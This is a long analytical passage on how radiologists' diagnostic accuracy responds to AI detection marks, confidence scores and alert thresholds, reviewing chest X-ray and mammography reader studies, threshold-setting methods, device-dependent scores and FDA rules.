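The simplest way for a program to explain its advice is to draw a box around the suspicious area. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which the radiologist Paul Yi and colleagues tested 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists. Each doctor diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some doctors saw a box around the region the advice was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had suggested, so they could compare the two images.

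| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the box made only a small difference, which could be due to chance. Doctors who saw a box spent about four seconds less considering the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They also agreed faster with both kinds of advice, according to a measure that combines agreement with speed. Yi warned of over-reliance, although the final diagnoses do not show that the box caused more errors.

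The box also did not make wrong advice easier to reject, though that would be expected if doctors used it to check the marked place. But the experiment compared two kinds of explanation, and no group received advice alone. The doctors also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some might have misdiagnosed the same X-rays without it. The AI's stated confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so, as in Du-Crow's experiments, it could not help anyone tell right advice from wrong.

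A small eye-tracking study shows how differently radiologists can respond to boxes. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. The boxes had no scores, but the radiologists knew that the software was supposed to have 80% sensitivity and specificity.

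When a box marked a real nodule, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also looked at more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, so the boxes did not cut the search short, at least on the correctly marked images that the main analysis covered. But in the study by Gommers and colleagues, mammography readers looked at less of the breast with AI.

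| Results without boxes, then with boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked nodules found | 70%, 83% | 82%, 99% | 64%, 85% |
| Unmarked nodules found, of 12 | 7, 8 | 8, 2 | 5, 7 |
| Falsely marked healthy X-rays called abnormal, of 12 | 0, 1 | 5, 10 | 0, 2 |

Radiologist 2 followed the boxes almost everywhere and read much faster than the other two. Copying the software led to many new errors where it was wrong, which suggests over-reliance, but it also removed most of this reader's false alarms on unmarked healthy X-rays. Overall, the boxes improved this reader's results on this set, with specificity rising from 63% to 82% while sensitivity hardly changed.

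The other two radiologists accepted many more true marks and few false ones, as they should with a useful display. But Radiologist 1 also called 27% of the unmarked healthy X-rays abnormal in the session with boxes, compared with 6% without. Accepting boxes can't explain that increase, because these X-rays had none. The session with boxes always came first, so some of the differences may reflect practice. The study had three readers and 12 images of each kind of error, so it is mainly useful as a test of the method.

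### What a score has to mean

A score improves the choice between marks only if high scores are more common on true marks than on false ones, that is, if their likelihood ratio is above 1. Suppose a reader is unsure about 100 marked places, ten of which are cancers, and recalls the women whose marks have a high score. If the software gives high scores to eight of the ten cancers and 18 of the 90 harmless places, the ratio is 80% / 20% = 4, and the reader recalls eight women with cancer and 18 without. If the software instead gives 26 high scores at random, the ratio is 1, and the reader recalls two or three women with cancer and about 23 without. The reader accepts 26 marks either way, so a rise in acceptance with the score does not show that the score is helping. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers accepted larger marks more often, both in women with cancer and in healthy women.

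The score also has to be informative about the places the reader is unsure about. If a program gave very high scores to obvious cancers and meaningless scores to everything else, its scores would look good on average but would help only with cancers the reader would recall anyway. ImageChecker seems to have met this condition. Samulski and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the software assessed masses about as well as experienced readers when the comparison included only places the readers had picked out. This may be why interactive CAD helped in Nijmegen even though many radiologists considered the software poor.

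Readers must also know how to interpret the scale, including which direction it runs and how much a given score should change their decision. On the Nijmegen workstation, a score close to zero meant a high probability of cancer, whereas Transpara's scores rise with suspicion. To see how well the readers weighed the scores, Samulski and colleagues compared them with a formula that took a weighted average of the reader's own rating and the software's. The table shows the share of cancers located, averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%.

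| Readers | Unaided | With interactive CAD | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |

The non-radiologists did better with the scores than the formula did, and the radiologists did worse. One radiologist's result fell from 30.2% to 25.7% with interactive CAD, although the formula would have raised it to 37.0%. With so few readers, the difference may be due to chance, but it resembles Collab-CXR's finding that radiologists often fail to benefit from an informative probability. The researchers expected readers to improve once they had learned the software's strengths and weaknesses. The radiologists had practised on only 10 to 30 cases, compared with 60 for the non-radiologists.

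A single score also doesn't show how reliable it is. A middling score may mean that about half of such lesions are cancer, or that the program has seen few images like this one. At the 2026 RSNA meeting, Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a framework that reports reliability separately. It sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should use their own judgment (Hall, 2026, *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*).

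This is a sensible response to the Collab-CXR results, in which intermediate AI probabilities made radiologists less accurate. Readers reportedly detected 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the framework (93% in the article's summary). The negative predictive value, the share of negative readings that were correct, rose from 66.4% unaided to 94.6%. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not change significantly.

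These results are hard to interpret together. If readers find many more cancers at the same specificity, they are better at telling which women have cancer, and the AUC should normally rise too. The study may have been too small to detect a rise, or readers may have recalled more healthy women, but not enough more to be statistically significant. The test set was also very unlike screening, since about a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in varied screening populations.

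Such studies would need to report separately on cancers that the framework places in the reliable-negative zone. A radiologist who would question an ordinary low score may not question one labelled reliable, so any cancers in that zone could be even harder to catch than those an ordinary program leaves unmarked.

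## One chest X-ray model at two thresholds

Training readers or showing them scores doesn't change the number of marks, but lowering the threshold increases it. The invented screening example assumed that a reader who sees twice as many false flags will still accept 5% of them. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, tested how radiologists respond to a change in threshold. At the University of Osaka, six radiologists read the same chest X-rays with one AI model at two thresholds. The team knew of no earlier study that had done this with readers rather than with software alone.

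### How the team chose the thresholds

The model is a research system that is not on sale. It is designed to detect lung opacities, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Lung opacities here are nodules, larger masses and areas of consolidation, where something other than air fills the lung. The model colours each suspicious region according to a confidence score from 0 to 1.

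To choose the thresholds, the team ran the model on 177 X-rays from another hospital and counted the abnormalities it found and its false marks per image. They excluded thresholds below 0.10, where false marks could become excessive, and made 0.10 the sensitive setting. For the strict setting, they searched in steps of 0.05 for the threshold that roughly halved the false marks. This gave 0.35 for opacities and 0.25 for the other two findings. They did not base either choice on how many false alarms one more correct finding is worth.

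The test set came from 375 patients, nearly all of whom had a CT scan within 14 days of the X-ray. CT was the reference standard, but lesions visible on CT but not on the X-ray were counted as absent. Opacities were present in 139 patients, effusions in 119 and pneumothorax in 29. Some patients had more than one of these findings, and 161 had none.

Three of the readers were residents and three were qualified radiologists with 10 to 23 years' experience. Each read all the X-rays unaided and then again with the marks at one threshold. After a month's break, they read them all unaided again and then with the marks at the other threshold. The order of the thresholds was random, and the readers could not change the threshold or see which one was in use.

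### The counts for lung opacities

| Lung opacities | Sensitive setting (0.10) | Strict setting (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone: true positives, of 139 | 135 | 129 |
| Model alone: false positives, of 236 | 144 | 107 |
| Average reader: true positives without and with CAD | 123.3, 127.8 | 122.2, 126.7 |
| Average reader: false positives without and with CAD | 106.7, 112.7 | 96.5, 100.7 |
| Readers' sensitivity without and with CAD | 88.7%, 92.0% | 87.9%, 91.1% |
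| Readers' specificity without and with CAD | 54.8%, 52.3% | 59.1%, 57.3% |

At the strict setting, the model gave false positives for 37 fewer patients, a 26% drop. The number of false marks may have fallen by more, because a patient with three false marks still counts as a false positive if one of them remains.

The readers' results changed much less between the two settings than the model's did. The marks added 4.5 true positives per reader at either setting. They also added 6.0 false positives per reader at the sensitive setting and 4.2 at the strict one. Removing the false marks from 37 patients therefore spared each reader about two false positives.

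### A difference that was there before the marks

The paper's main result is that readers using CAD had higher specificity at the strict setting (57.3%) than at the sensitive one (52.3%, p < 0.001), with no significant loss of sensitivity. But in the sessions with the strict setting, the readers were already stricter before they saw any marks.

Six readers each judged 236 patients without an opacity, making 1,416 decisions in each condition. With CAD, they correctly cleared the patient in 740 of these at the sensitive setting and 812 at the strict one, a gap of 72. Without CAD, the figures were 776 and 837, a gap of 61. About 85% of the difference existed before the marks appeared. The remaining 11 decisions are a difference of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by the paper's p-values, the readers reversed roughly 160 decisions about these patients after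 seeing the marks at the sensitive setting and 120 at the strict one.

Readers may have been stricter in one month than in another. The p-value of less than 0.001 does not rule this out, because the test assumes that decisions are independent, but a small shift in one reader's strictness can change dozens of decisions at once. The team also compared AUCs using a method that allows for differences between readers, and found no clear advantage for either setting (0.799 and 0.807, p = 0.39).

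Another possible explanation is that the readers worked through the cases over several sittings, and those who had seen many opacities marked in one sitting may have reported them more readily in the next, even before the marks appeared. Part of the gap of 61 would then be an effect of the threshold, and the design cannot rule this out. But unaided specificity also differed between sessions in *Elbow trauma in children*, in which eight radiologists read X-rays with two different AI models. Their specificity was 0.89 and 0.83 with the models, and had been 0.89 and 0.86 without them, so half of that gap was also there beforehand.

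Tomiyama and colleagues consider their comparison between the settings more robust than the comparison between readings with and without CAD, because a month separated the two sessions. The break reduces the influence of memory, but it also gives readers time to become more or less strict. Comparing the changes within each session removes most of that problem, though readers can change their minds on a second look even without CAD marks.

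The result for sensitivity depends on whether a true positive must have the correct location. Readers also had to say which side and which third of the lung the opacity was in. When location counts, the strict setting reduced the model's true positives by 15 (from 128 to 113) rather than six. In at least nine of those 15 patients, the mark on the real opacity disappeared but a false mark elsewhere remained, so the patient still counted as flagged when location was ignored.

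With the model's marks, readers correctly located an average of 5.2 more opacities each at the sensitive setting and 3.5 more at the strict one. The sensitive setting's lower threshold led to about 1.7 more located opacities and 1.8 more false positives per reader than the strict setting. At both settings, the marks added about 1.2 false positives for each additional opacity located. These differences between the settings are too small to be certain of, but they are no reason to think that the strict setting achieved its higher specificity without readers locating fewer opacities.

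### Effusion and pneumothorax

For pleural effusion, the marks improved readers' sensitivity and specificity at both settings. Readers alone wrongly reported an effusion in about 38 of the 256 patients without one. The model did so in 24 at the sensitive setting and nine at the strict one. With the marks, readers made about eight fewer false positives at either setting, even though the model made 15 more at the lower threshold. Readers probably dropped doubtful findings that the model hadn't marked.

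Readers' sensitivity rose from 85.6% to 89.8% with the sensitive setting and from 84.5% to 87.4% with the strict one. Most of the improvement was in small effusions, which may only blunt the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. Readers found 74% of these unaided and 84% with the sensitive setting. The sensitive setting seems the better choice here, although about half of its 2.4-point lead with CAD was already present in the unaided readings.

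The model's effusion marks were also more often correct than its opacity marks. At the sensitive setting, 82% of the patients it flagged for effusion had one, while 48% of those it flagged for opacities had them.

For pneumothorax, the readers' results differed between the two settings in ways the threshold can hardly have caused. The model found all 29 cases at both settings and wrongly flagged five patients at one and four at the other, so the readers saw almost the same output twice. Yet their sensitivity rose from 90.8% to 97.7% at the strict setting (p = 0.003) and only from 93.1% to 94.3% at the sensitive one (p = 0.75). Their specificity fell significantly only at the sensitive setting, although with CAD they cleared the same number of patients at both, 2,059 out of 2,076. Pneumothorax was rare in the set, so its percentages are less stable than those for opacities, but the result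 is a reason not to read much into a change that is significant at only one setting.

### Experience, medical devices and time

That warning applies to the paper's comparison of reader groups. For opacities, the marks lowered specificity among the qualified radiologists at both thresholds but did not significantly change it among the residents. In the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, false marks misled the residents most.

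The qualified radiologists' sensitivity rose significantly with the strict setting (p = 0.002) but not with the sensitive one (p = 0.12). Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that the large number of marks at the sensitive setting made the radiologists rely less on the model. But the radiologists' specificity also fell at that setting (p = 0.005), which should not have happened if they were disregarding the marks. With three readers in each group, chance is enough to explain the difference in sensitivity results between the two settings.

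Pacemakers, catheters and other devices were visible on 37 X-rays, and 20 of these patients had no opacity. The model wrongly flagged 18 of the 20 at the sensitive setting and 11 at the strict one. The readers' specificity in these patients fell from 45.0% to 41.7% with the sensitive setting and rose from 46.7% to 47.5% with the strict one. The sensitive setting therefore put false marks on seven more patients than the strict one but added less than one false positive per reader.

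Readings with the marks took 41% to 46% less time than unaided ones, but the readers had just seen the same images, and the team does not treat this as a real saving. Reading time did not differ significantly between the two thresholds. The average difference was about two seconds, so the extra marks at the lower threshold added little time.

### Four commercial systems in Munich

The Osaka test set contained far more disease than the X-rays a hospital usually sees. Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich instead tested four commercial AI systems on 1,200 consecutive patients. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* (2026), five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays once without AI and once with each system. They read the cases in random order, with at least two weeks between readings. They looked for pneumothorax,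 effusions, nodules, infiltrates (hazy areas that often mean infection) and masses in the middle of the chest.

None of the systems consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For effusions and nodules, several pairings of radiologist and system were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. This added confidence was poorly calibrated, because accuracy did not consistently improve with it.

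The effusion results seem to contradict those from Osaka. The most likely reason is that the Osaka model made fewer false positives for effusion than its readers did, so following it removed errors, whereas following a system that makes more false positives than the reader adds them. The Munich study compared different products without varying any product's threshold, so it cannot show whether a stricter threshold would have prevented the losses.

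Two features of the study make the losses less certain. Five readers and four systems give 20 comparisons for each of the five findings, so some will look worse by chance. The reference standard was the final clinical report, with CT where available, so a radiologist who accepted an AI mark on a real finding that the report had overlooked would have been scored as making a false positive. Still, the lack of any consistent gain across four products is fairly strong evidence that buying such a system does not by itself make radiologists more accurate.

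### How many false marks get through

Radiology Business reports an optimistic conclusion from an earlier chest X-ray study, that all the readers could reject the AI's false findings while benefiting from the true ones. The Osaka counts allow a rough test of whether readers can reject false findings.

At the lower threshold, the model wrongly flagged 37 more patients for opacities than at the higher one, and false positives per reader rose by 1.8 more, which is about 5% of the 37. But readers working alone had already wrongly reported opacities in about 43% of the patients who had none, so a mark could add an error in perhaps 21 of the 37. The net increase of 1.8 is about 9% of those 21.

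Even this figure may be too low, because readers also withdrew some false positives after seeing the model's output. Judging by the number of reversed decisions, each reader added about 16 false positives and withdrew ten at the sensitive setting, and added 12 and withdrew eight at the strict one. The lower threshold therefore led each reader to add about four more false positives, or one in five of the 21. Readers seem to have rejected 80% to 90% of the additional false marks that could have misled them. This estimate is imprecise because, allowing for chance, the net increase could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about seven patients per reader. Some of the rejected marks may also have been on real lesions that showed on CT but that the team had judged invisible on the X-ray.

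The evidence for the second half of the claim is weaker. In the sessions with the sensitive setting, the average reader missed about 16 of the 139 patients with an opacity when reading alone. The model missed four, so it must have flagged at least 12 of those 16. With its help, the reader's true positives rose by 4.5, so more than 60% of these correct flags brought no net gain. The Chicago mammography readers and de Hoop's chest X-ray readers also rejected most of the correct marks on cancers they had missed.

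*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* describes two junior radiologists who were similarly reluctant. The AI marked 173 nodules, while a senior radiologist reported 92. With the AI's help, the juniors' totals rose only from 52 to 66 and from 54 to 65. They left out most of the AI's excess marks, but still reported many fewer nodules than the senior radiologist.

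In other tasks, readers can be much worse at rejecting the AI's false positives. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, they followed about three quarters of them. Their AUC was only 0.689 without AI and 0.900 with it, so deferring to the AI helped them overall, but they had little ability to recognise its mistakes. They would probably have made some of these errors without the AI.

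Readers' ability to reject wrong AI opinions may also fail to make up for a threshold that is too low. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI's specificity was lower at the chosen threshold, and final decisions were less accurate after an AI's opinion (80.8%) than after a person's (85.0%).

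Readers in ordinary practice are probably stricter than those in Osaka, who even when reading alone gave a positive reading for nearly half of the patients who had no opacity. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, specificity was 98% in screening and 67% in the test set, which had a high proportion of cancers.

However, readers have to be much better at rejecting false marks in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three AI models on X-rays from a Japanese lung cancer screening programme. The models made 0.065 to 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the human first readers. In 10,000 healthy people, that is 650 to 1,470 false positives from the AI and about 20 from the human readers. If readers accepted 5% of the AI's false marks, they would add 33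 to 74 false positives to their own 20. To add fewer than 20, they would have to reject 97% to 99% of the false marks. Some increase could be worth accepting, because the models also detected 62.5% to 77.3% of the abnormalities in the study, compared with 59.3% for the first readers. That benefit would depend on readers accepting the correct marks.

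## Thresholds set by the hospital or the reader

In Osaka, Tomiyama and colleagues chose both thresholds, and the readers couldn't change them. The manufacturer usually sets the threshold in commercial products, but a hospital could set it for its own patients and machines, or each radiologist could set it at the workstation. The manufacturer has large test sets with known diagnoses, but doesn't know how common each disease is in a particular hospital or how the hospital's machines affect the scores, both of which the hospital can measure. Radiologists know the patient and how many false marks they can tolerate, but they rarely find out which true marks a stricter threshold would hide.

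### Choosing a threshold from the hospital's own alerts

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs to know how many cases of disease each setting would detect and how many false alerts it would produce. Measuring this on routine patients requires experts to read many images, because most findings are uncommon. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, describe a way to avoid most of that work. The team, from LMU University Hospital in Munich and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, used a chest X-ray AI that was not yet on sale.

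They first measured the AI's sensitivity at each threshold on 563 X-rays that contained many abnormalities and that six radiologists had read. They then ran the AI on a year's worth of routine X-rays, 15,786 in total, and recorded the alert rate at each threshold. This second step needs no diagnoses. The two steps together show how many alerts the hospital would have to accept to reach a given sensitivity.

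The team lowered the threshold separately for inpatients and outpatients until one more percentage point of sensitivity would raise the alert rate by more than one point. Another radiologist then read 200 routine X-rays from each group so the team could compare the new thresholds with the developer's defaults.

| Default, then new setting | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
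| Effusion, inpatients | 0.145, 0.033 | 76.3%, 93.5% | 88.8%, 66.4% | 40.6%, 59.1% |
| Effusion, outpatients | 0.145, 0.009 | 46.8%, 87.2% | 98.0%, 69.3% | 10.6%, 44.0% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 0.185, 0.090 | 58.6%, 82.8% | 85.2%, 58.5% | 33.8%, 56.8% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 0.185, 0.044 | 53.2%, 97.9% | 86.9%, 29.4% | 18.2%, 69.9% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089, 0.186 | 90.9%, 90.9% | 68.3%, 82.0% | 38.7%, 22.0% |
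| Nodules, outpatients | 0.089, 0.022 | 81.3%, 93.8% | 77.7%, 32.6% | 26.9%, 65.4% |

Of the 200 inpatients, 93 had an effusion. The lower threshold flagged 16 more of them, along with 24 more of the 107 patients without one. At the default setting, 86% of flagged inpatients and 19% of unflagged ones had an effusion. At the lower threshold, the figures were 71% and 8%. A radiologist who didn't know about the change would therefore overestimate the chance of an effusion in both flagged and unflagged patients.

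For nodules in inpatients, the method instead gave a higher threshold, which cut alerts from 38.7% to 22.0% of X-rays with no loss of sensitivity. The evidence for fewer false alerts is much stronger than the evidence for unchanged sensitivity, because only 11 of these inpatients had a nodule, and the AI flagged ten of them at either threshold. Even if the higher threshold loses a quarter of the nodules that the AI would otherwise flag, there is about a 1 in 18 chance that all ten would stay flagged. When the team tried the same threshold on outpatients, the AI found 11 of 16 nodules instead of 13.

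No radiologist read X-rays with any of the new settings. In Osaka, changing the threshold affected the model's output far more than it affected the readers' decisions, so a 17-point gain for the software could mean a much smaller gain for the radiologist. Many of the 16 additional effusions would probably have been obvious without a mark.

### What the stopping rule assumes

Rudolph and colleagues contrast their method with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Researchers commonly choose the threshold at which this index is highest. The team argues that the new method also takes prevalence into account. But consider what goes into the alert rate:

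alert rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If sensitivity and the alert rate both rise by one point, the false-positive rate must also rise by one point, whatever the prevalence. This is where Youden's index stops rising. If sensitivity is the same in the hospital's patients as in the test set, as the method assumes, prevalence does not affect the threshold. The inpatient and outpatient thresholds then differ only because the AI scores disease-free patients differently in the two groups. Detecting these differences without expert readings is still an advantage of the method.

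The method also fixes how many false alerts one more correct alert is worth. At the stopping point, the last alerts added are correct only as often as the disease occurs in the whole group. By the rule *p* > *h* / (*h* + *b*), where *h* is now the harm of a false alert, stopping there is right only if *h* / (*h* + *b*) equals the prevalence. About 46.5% of inpatients had an effusion, so the method treats finding one more effusion as worth only 1.2 false alerts. The figure is 11.5 for outpatient nodules, which had a prevalence of 8.0%, and would be 199 for breast screening with a prevalence of 0.5%.

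These values depend on how common a finding is, but not on how serious it is. By the same calculation, finding a pneumothorax justifies seven false alerts in an inpatient and 39 in an outpatient. It may be reasonable to treat the two differently, since an inpatient's doctors often know about the pneumothorax already, but the calculation doesn't include this. Rudolph and colleagues describe their threshold as the limit of justifiable sensitivity and suggest that hospitals could choose one between it and the default. That limit may be far too low for a rare finding, while an even lower threshold could be justified for a common and dangerous one.

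The method didn't fully work as intended on the routine patients either. In three of the five rows where the threshold fell, the alert rate rose by more points than sensitivity did. The difference for inpatient effusions is small enough to be chance, but for outpatient nodules the alert rate rose by 38.5 points while sensitivity rose by 12.5, or two more nodules. A likely reason is that the sensitivity figures came from a selected set of emergency patients rather than routine ones, and that the reference standard counted a finding as present even if a radiologist had rated it "unlikely". The threshold has to fall a long way to catch such doubtful findings. A hospital that uses this method would therefore be wise to have someone read a sample of its own images before switching, as the Munich team did.

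### One cutoff on three makes of machine

A hospital may also need its own threshold because different machines produce different images. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The women had 130 cancers, including 15 found within a year of a negative screening result. The program gives each examination a score up to 100. The team used Youden's index to find the best single cutoff, 23, and then the best cutoff for each make of machine.

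| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Flagged at a cutoff of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at a cutoff of 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Best cutoff for the machine | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at that cutoff | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at that cutoff | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

Differences between the women do not explain this. Cancer was about equally common in those examined on Philips and Siemens machines, and scores on Philips machines remained about ten points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors.

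With a separate cutoff for each machine, the program flagged 12.7% of all examinations instead of 18.6% and found two more cancers. The lower cutoff on the Philips machines added roughly 200 flags and found four more cancers, or one for every 50 flags added. The higher cutoff on the Siemens machines removed about 1,250 flags and missed two more cancers, or one for about every 600 flags removed. Shifting flags from the Siemens machines to the Philips machines is clearly worthwhile, although the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated because the team chose and tested the cutoffs on the same women.

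At this prevalence, Youden's index counts one more detected cancer as worth about 170 false flags. In the simulation, every flagged woman went straight to recall, which Blum and colleagues say would not be legally or ethically acceptable in practice. If one cancer is worth 30 false recalls, as in the invented example, all three cutoffs are too low for direct recall, but they might suit a program whose flags a radiologist reviews.

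A new threshold can't make up for poor scores. On the Philips machines, the AI found 27 of 35 cancers at its best threshold, while the screening programme's radiologists had found 33. Blum and colleagues suspect the developer trained the AI on too few Philips images, and advise against using an AI on machines where it performs this badly.

Differences between machines can also mislead radiologists who see the scores. Among cancers found at screening, the median score was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. A radiologist used to how cancers score on Siemens images would find a 28 reassuring. Neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference at first. Separate thresholds would make flags more consistent across machines, but the displayed scores would still mislead radiologists unless the software converted them to a common scale.

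### Examinations that no radiologist reads

The threshold matters even more if the hospital uses the AI to remove examinations from the radiologist's worklist, because then nobody checks the unflagged cases. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how a practice could compare thresholds for this purpose. They applied Mirai, an openly available model that predicts breast cancer risk, to 114,229 past mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. In their simulation, radiologists would read only mammograms that scored above the threshold.

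| Cutoff | 0.05 | 0.20 (highest Youden's index) |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations removed | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had recalled | 30 | 141 |
| Healthy women among them whom the radiologists had recalled | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Going from the lower cutoff to the higher one would lose 111 more of the cancers that radiologists had found and spare 3,359 healthy women a recall. That is about 30 false recalls avoided per lost cancer, so at the invented value of 30 false recalls per cancer, the two cutoffs would be almost equally good, before counting the reading time saved. A practice that values a cancer at 100 false recalls should choose the lower cutoff.

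Bernstein and colleagues also consider that radiologists might read the remaining mammograms better, since there would be fewer of them and a larger share would show cancer. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in that group, the lower cutoff would not increase missed cancers overall, while the higher one would lead to 121 more. The team stresses that the 30% is hypothetical. If the true figure were 10%, even the lower cutoff would lead to about 17 more missed cancers.

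A hospital also has to consider how much arbitration a threshold creates. In British-style double reading, cases on which the two readers disagree go to arbitration, where others settle them. The more often an AI second reader calls for recall, the more cases go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used a threshold fixed in advance on separate data. The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of some women whose cancers appeared only later, although the AI had located the cancer correctly in around half of these cases. A lower threshold would have sent the arbitrators more such cancers, but also more false alarms to make them sceptical.

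### When radiologists want a different threshold

These calculations leave out individual radiologists' preferences. Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *It depends*, explored those preferences in 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists, nine senior and four in training, in Denmark and Kenya. They showed the radiologists prototypes of a chest X-ray AI. A later version let the radiologists set one threshold for all findings or a separate one for each.

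The radiologists wanted low thresholds for findings that call for immediate action. One would lower the threshold for pneumothorax to find every case, and raise it for fibrosis (scarring of the lung), which is rarely urgent. Another said a doctor may treat a suspected infection even if the X-ray is normal, so missing a pneumonia matters less than missing a pneumothorax, which may need a chest tube. This is the reasoning behind *h* / (*h* + *b*), with a different *b* for each finding. The Munich method gave almost the opposite result for inpatients, halving the threshold for consolidation and hardly changing the one for pneumothorax. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that catching more pneumonia in hospital might help because patients could get antibiotics early, so doctors may disagree about the values themselves.

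Both junior and senior radiologists thought that juniors should see only high-certainty AI marks, because doubtful ones would confuse them and make more work for their supervisors. The aneurysm experiment only partly supports this, because true marks also helped its residents the most, and a high threshold would remove some of those marks.

One radiologist wanted to vary the threshold by day of the week, with a lower setting on Fridays that could help ensure no X-ray with a critical finding waited over the weekend, when few doctors are on duty. This makes sense if the AI's alerts determine which X-rays the radiologist reads first. If the alerts are instead marks to check during the reading, a lower threshold adds work on one of the busiest days.

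The participants disagreed about who should set the threshold. A senior radiologist with administrative experience in a large Kenyan hospital wanted each reader to set it, because colleagues differed in ability. The same radiologist expected managers of a private hospital, worried about lawsuits, to insist on a setting that caught everything, which would irritate some radiologists.

Many participants found the numbers arbitrary because they could not tell what a change would do in practice. The researchers added an estimate of the false positives at each setting, but both junior and senior radiologists still found the effect hard to imagine. Zając and colleagues nevertheless recommend letting users adjust thresholds. Their sessions are good evidence of what radiologists would like to control and why, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone read more accurately after changing a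 setting.

### What products and regulators allow

Some products don't let the hospital or the reader set the threshold. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, compared two commercial programs on 1,707 X-rays from a university hospital in Ankara. They had to use the manufacturers' default thresholds because probability scores and adjustable thresholds "were not available for both tools", so at least one lacked them.

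Results at the default thresholds differed widely. For pneumothorax, one program found 12 of the 20 visible cases, and 38% of its alerts were correct. The other found 17, but only 4% of its alerts were correct, which means roughly 400 false alarms. The second program produced almost 80 additional false alarms for each of the five extra cases it found. With only 20 cases, these figures are rough, and the programs may differ in quality as well as in threshold. Still, if the manufacturer has locked the threshold, a hospital that finds this rate of false alarms unacceptable can do little except change products.

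US rules allow manufacturers to offer a choice of thresholds. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA recommends that if doctors can select the threshold, the manufacturer should report the software's performance on its own at each available setting or across the whole range. For programs that mark mammograms or lung nodules on X-rays, the manufacturer must also show that the product improves readers' performance when used as instructed, according to the FDA's companion guidance on reader studies. This is difficult with a continuous slider, because a reader study at one setting is weak evidence about readers at another. Two or three fixed settings would be much easier to test.

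A manufacturer that changes the threshold of a product already on sale may need new clearance, since the FDA may treat a change to the algorithm's parameters as a significant modification. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that manufacturers can now submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application each time. The FDA published the final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Such a plan could presumably cover thresholds for new machines or patient groups, but it does not permit a hospital to alter a product in ways the manufacturer has not provided for.

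Oversight may shift towards hospitals. In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology AI, including detection software, from part of the clearance process in return for added controls. In its comments, the American College of Radiology (ACR) calls for quality programmes at each site, backed by accreditation, to check AI before, during and after its introduction. A hospital with such a programme would be much better placed to choose a threshold than one that only installs the product.

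Rudolph and colleagues warn that anyone working with an approved product in Europe must comply fully with the regulations, and they recommend user-adjusted thresholds only where those regulations allow them.

### Should readers choose for themselves?

No published study appears to have let radiologists set their own threshold and then measured how well they read with it. The closest evidence comes from sleep medicine. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people used an AI that marks arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings and whose threshold was deliberately set low. Four of them wanted a higher threshold, three were satisfied and one wanted a lower one, but six of the eight did not want a slider to adjust it themselves. The researchers suggest offering two or three tested settings instead.

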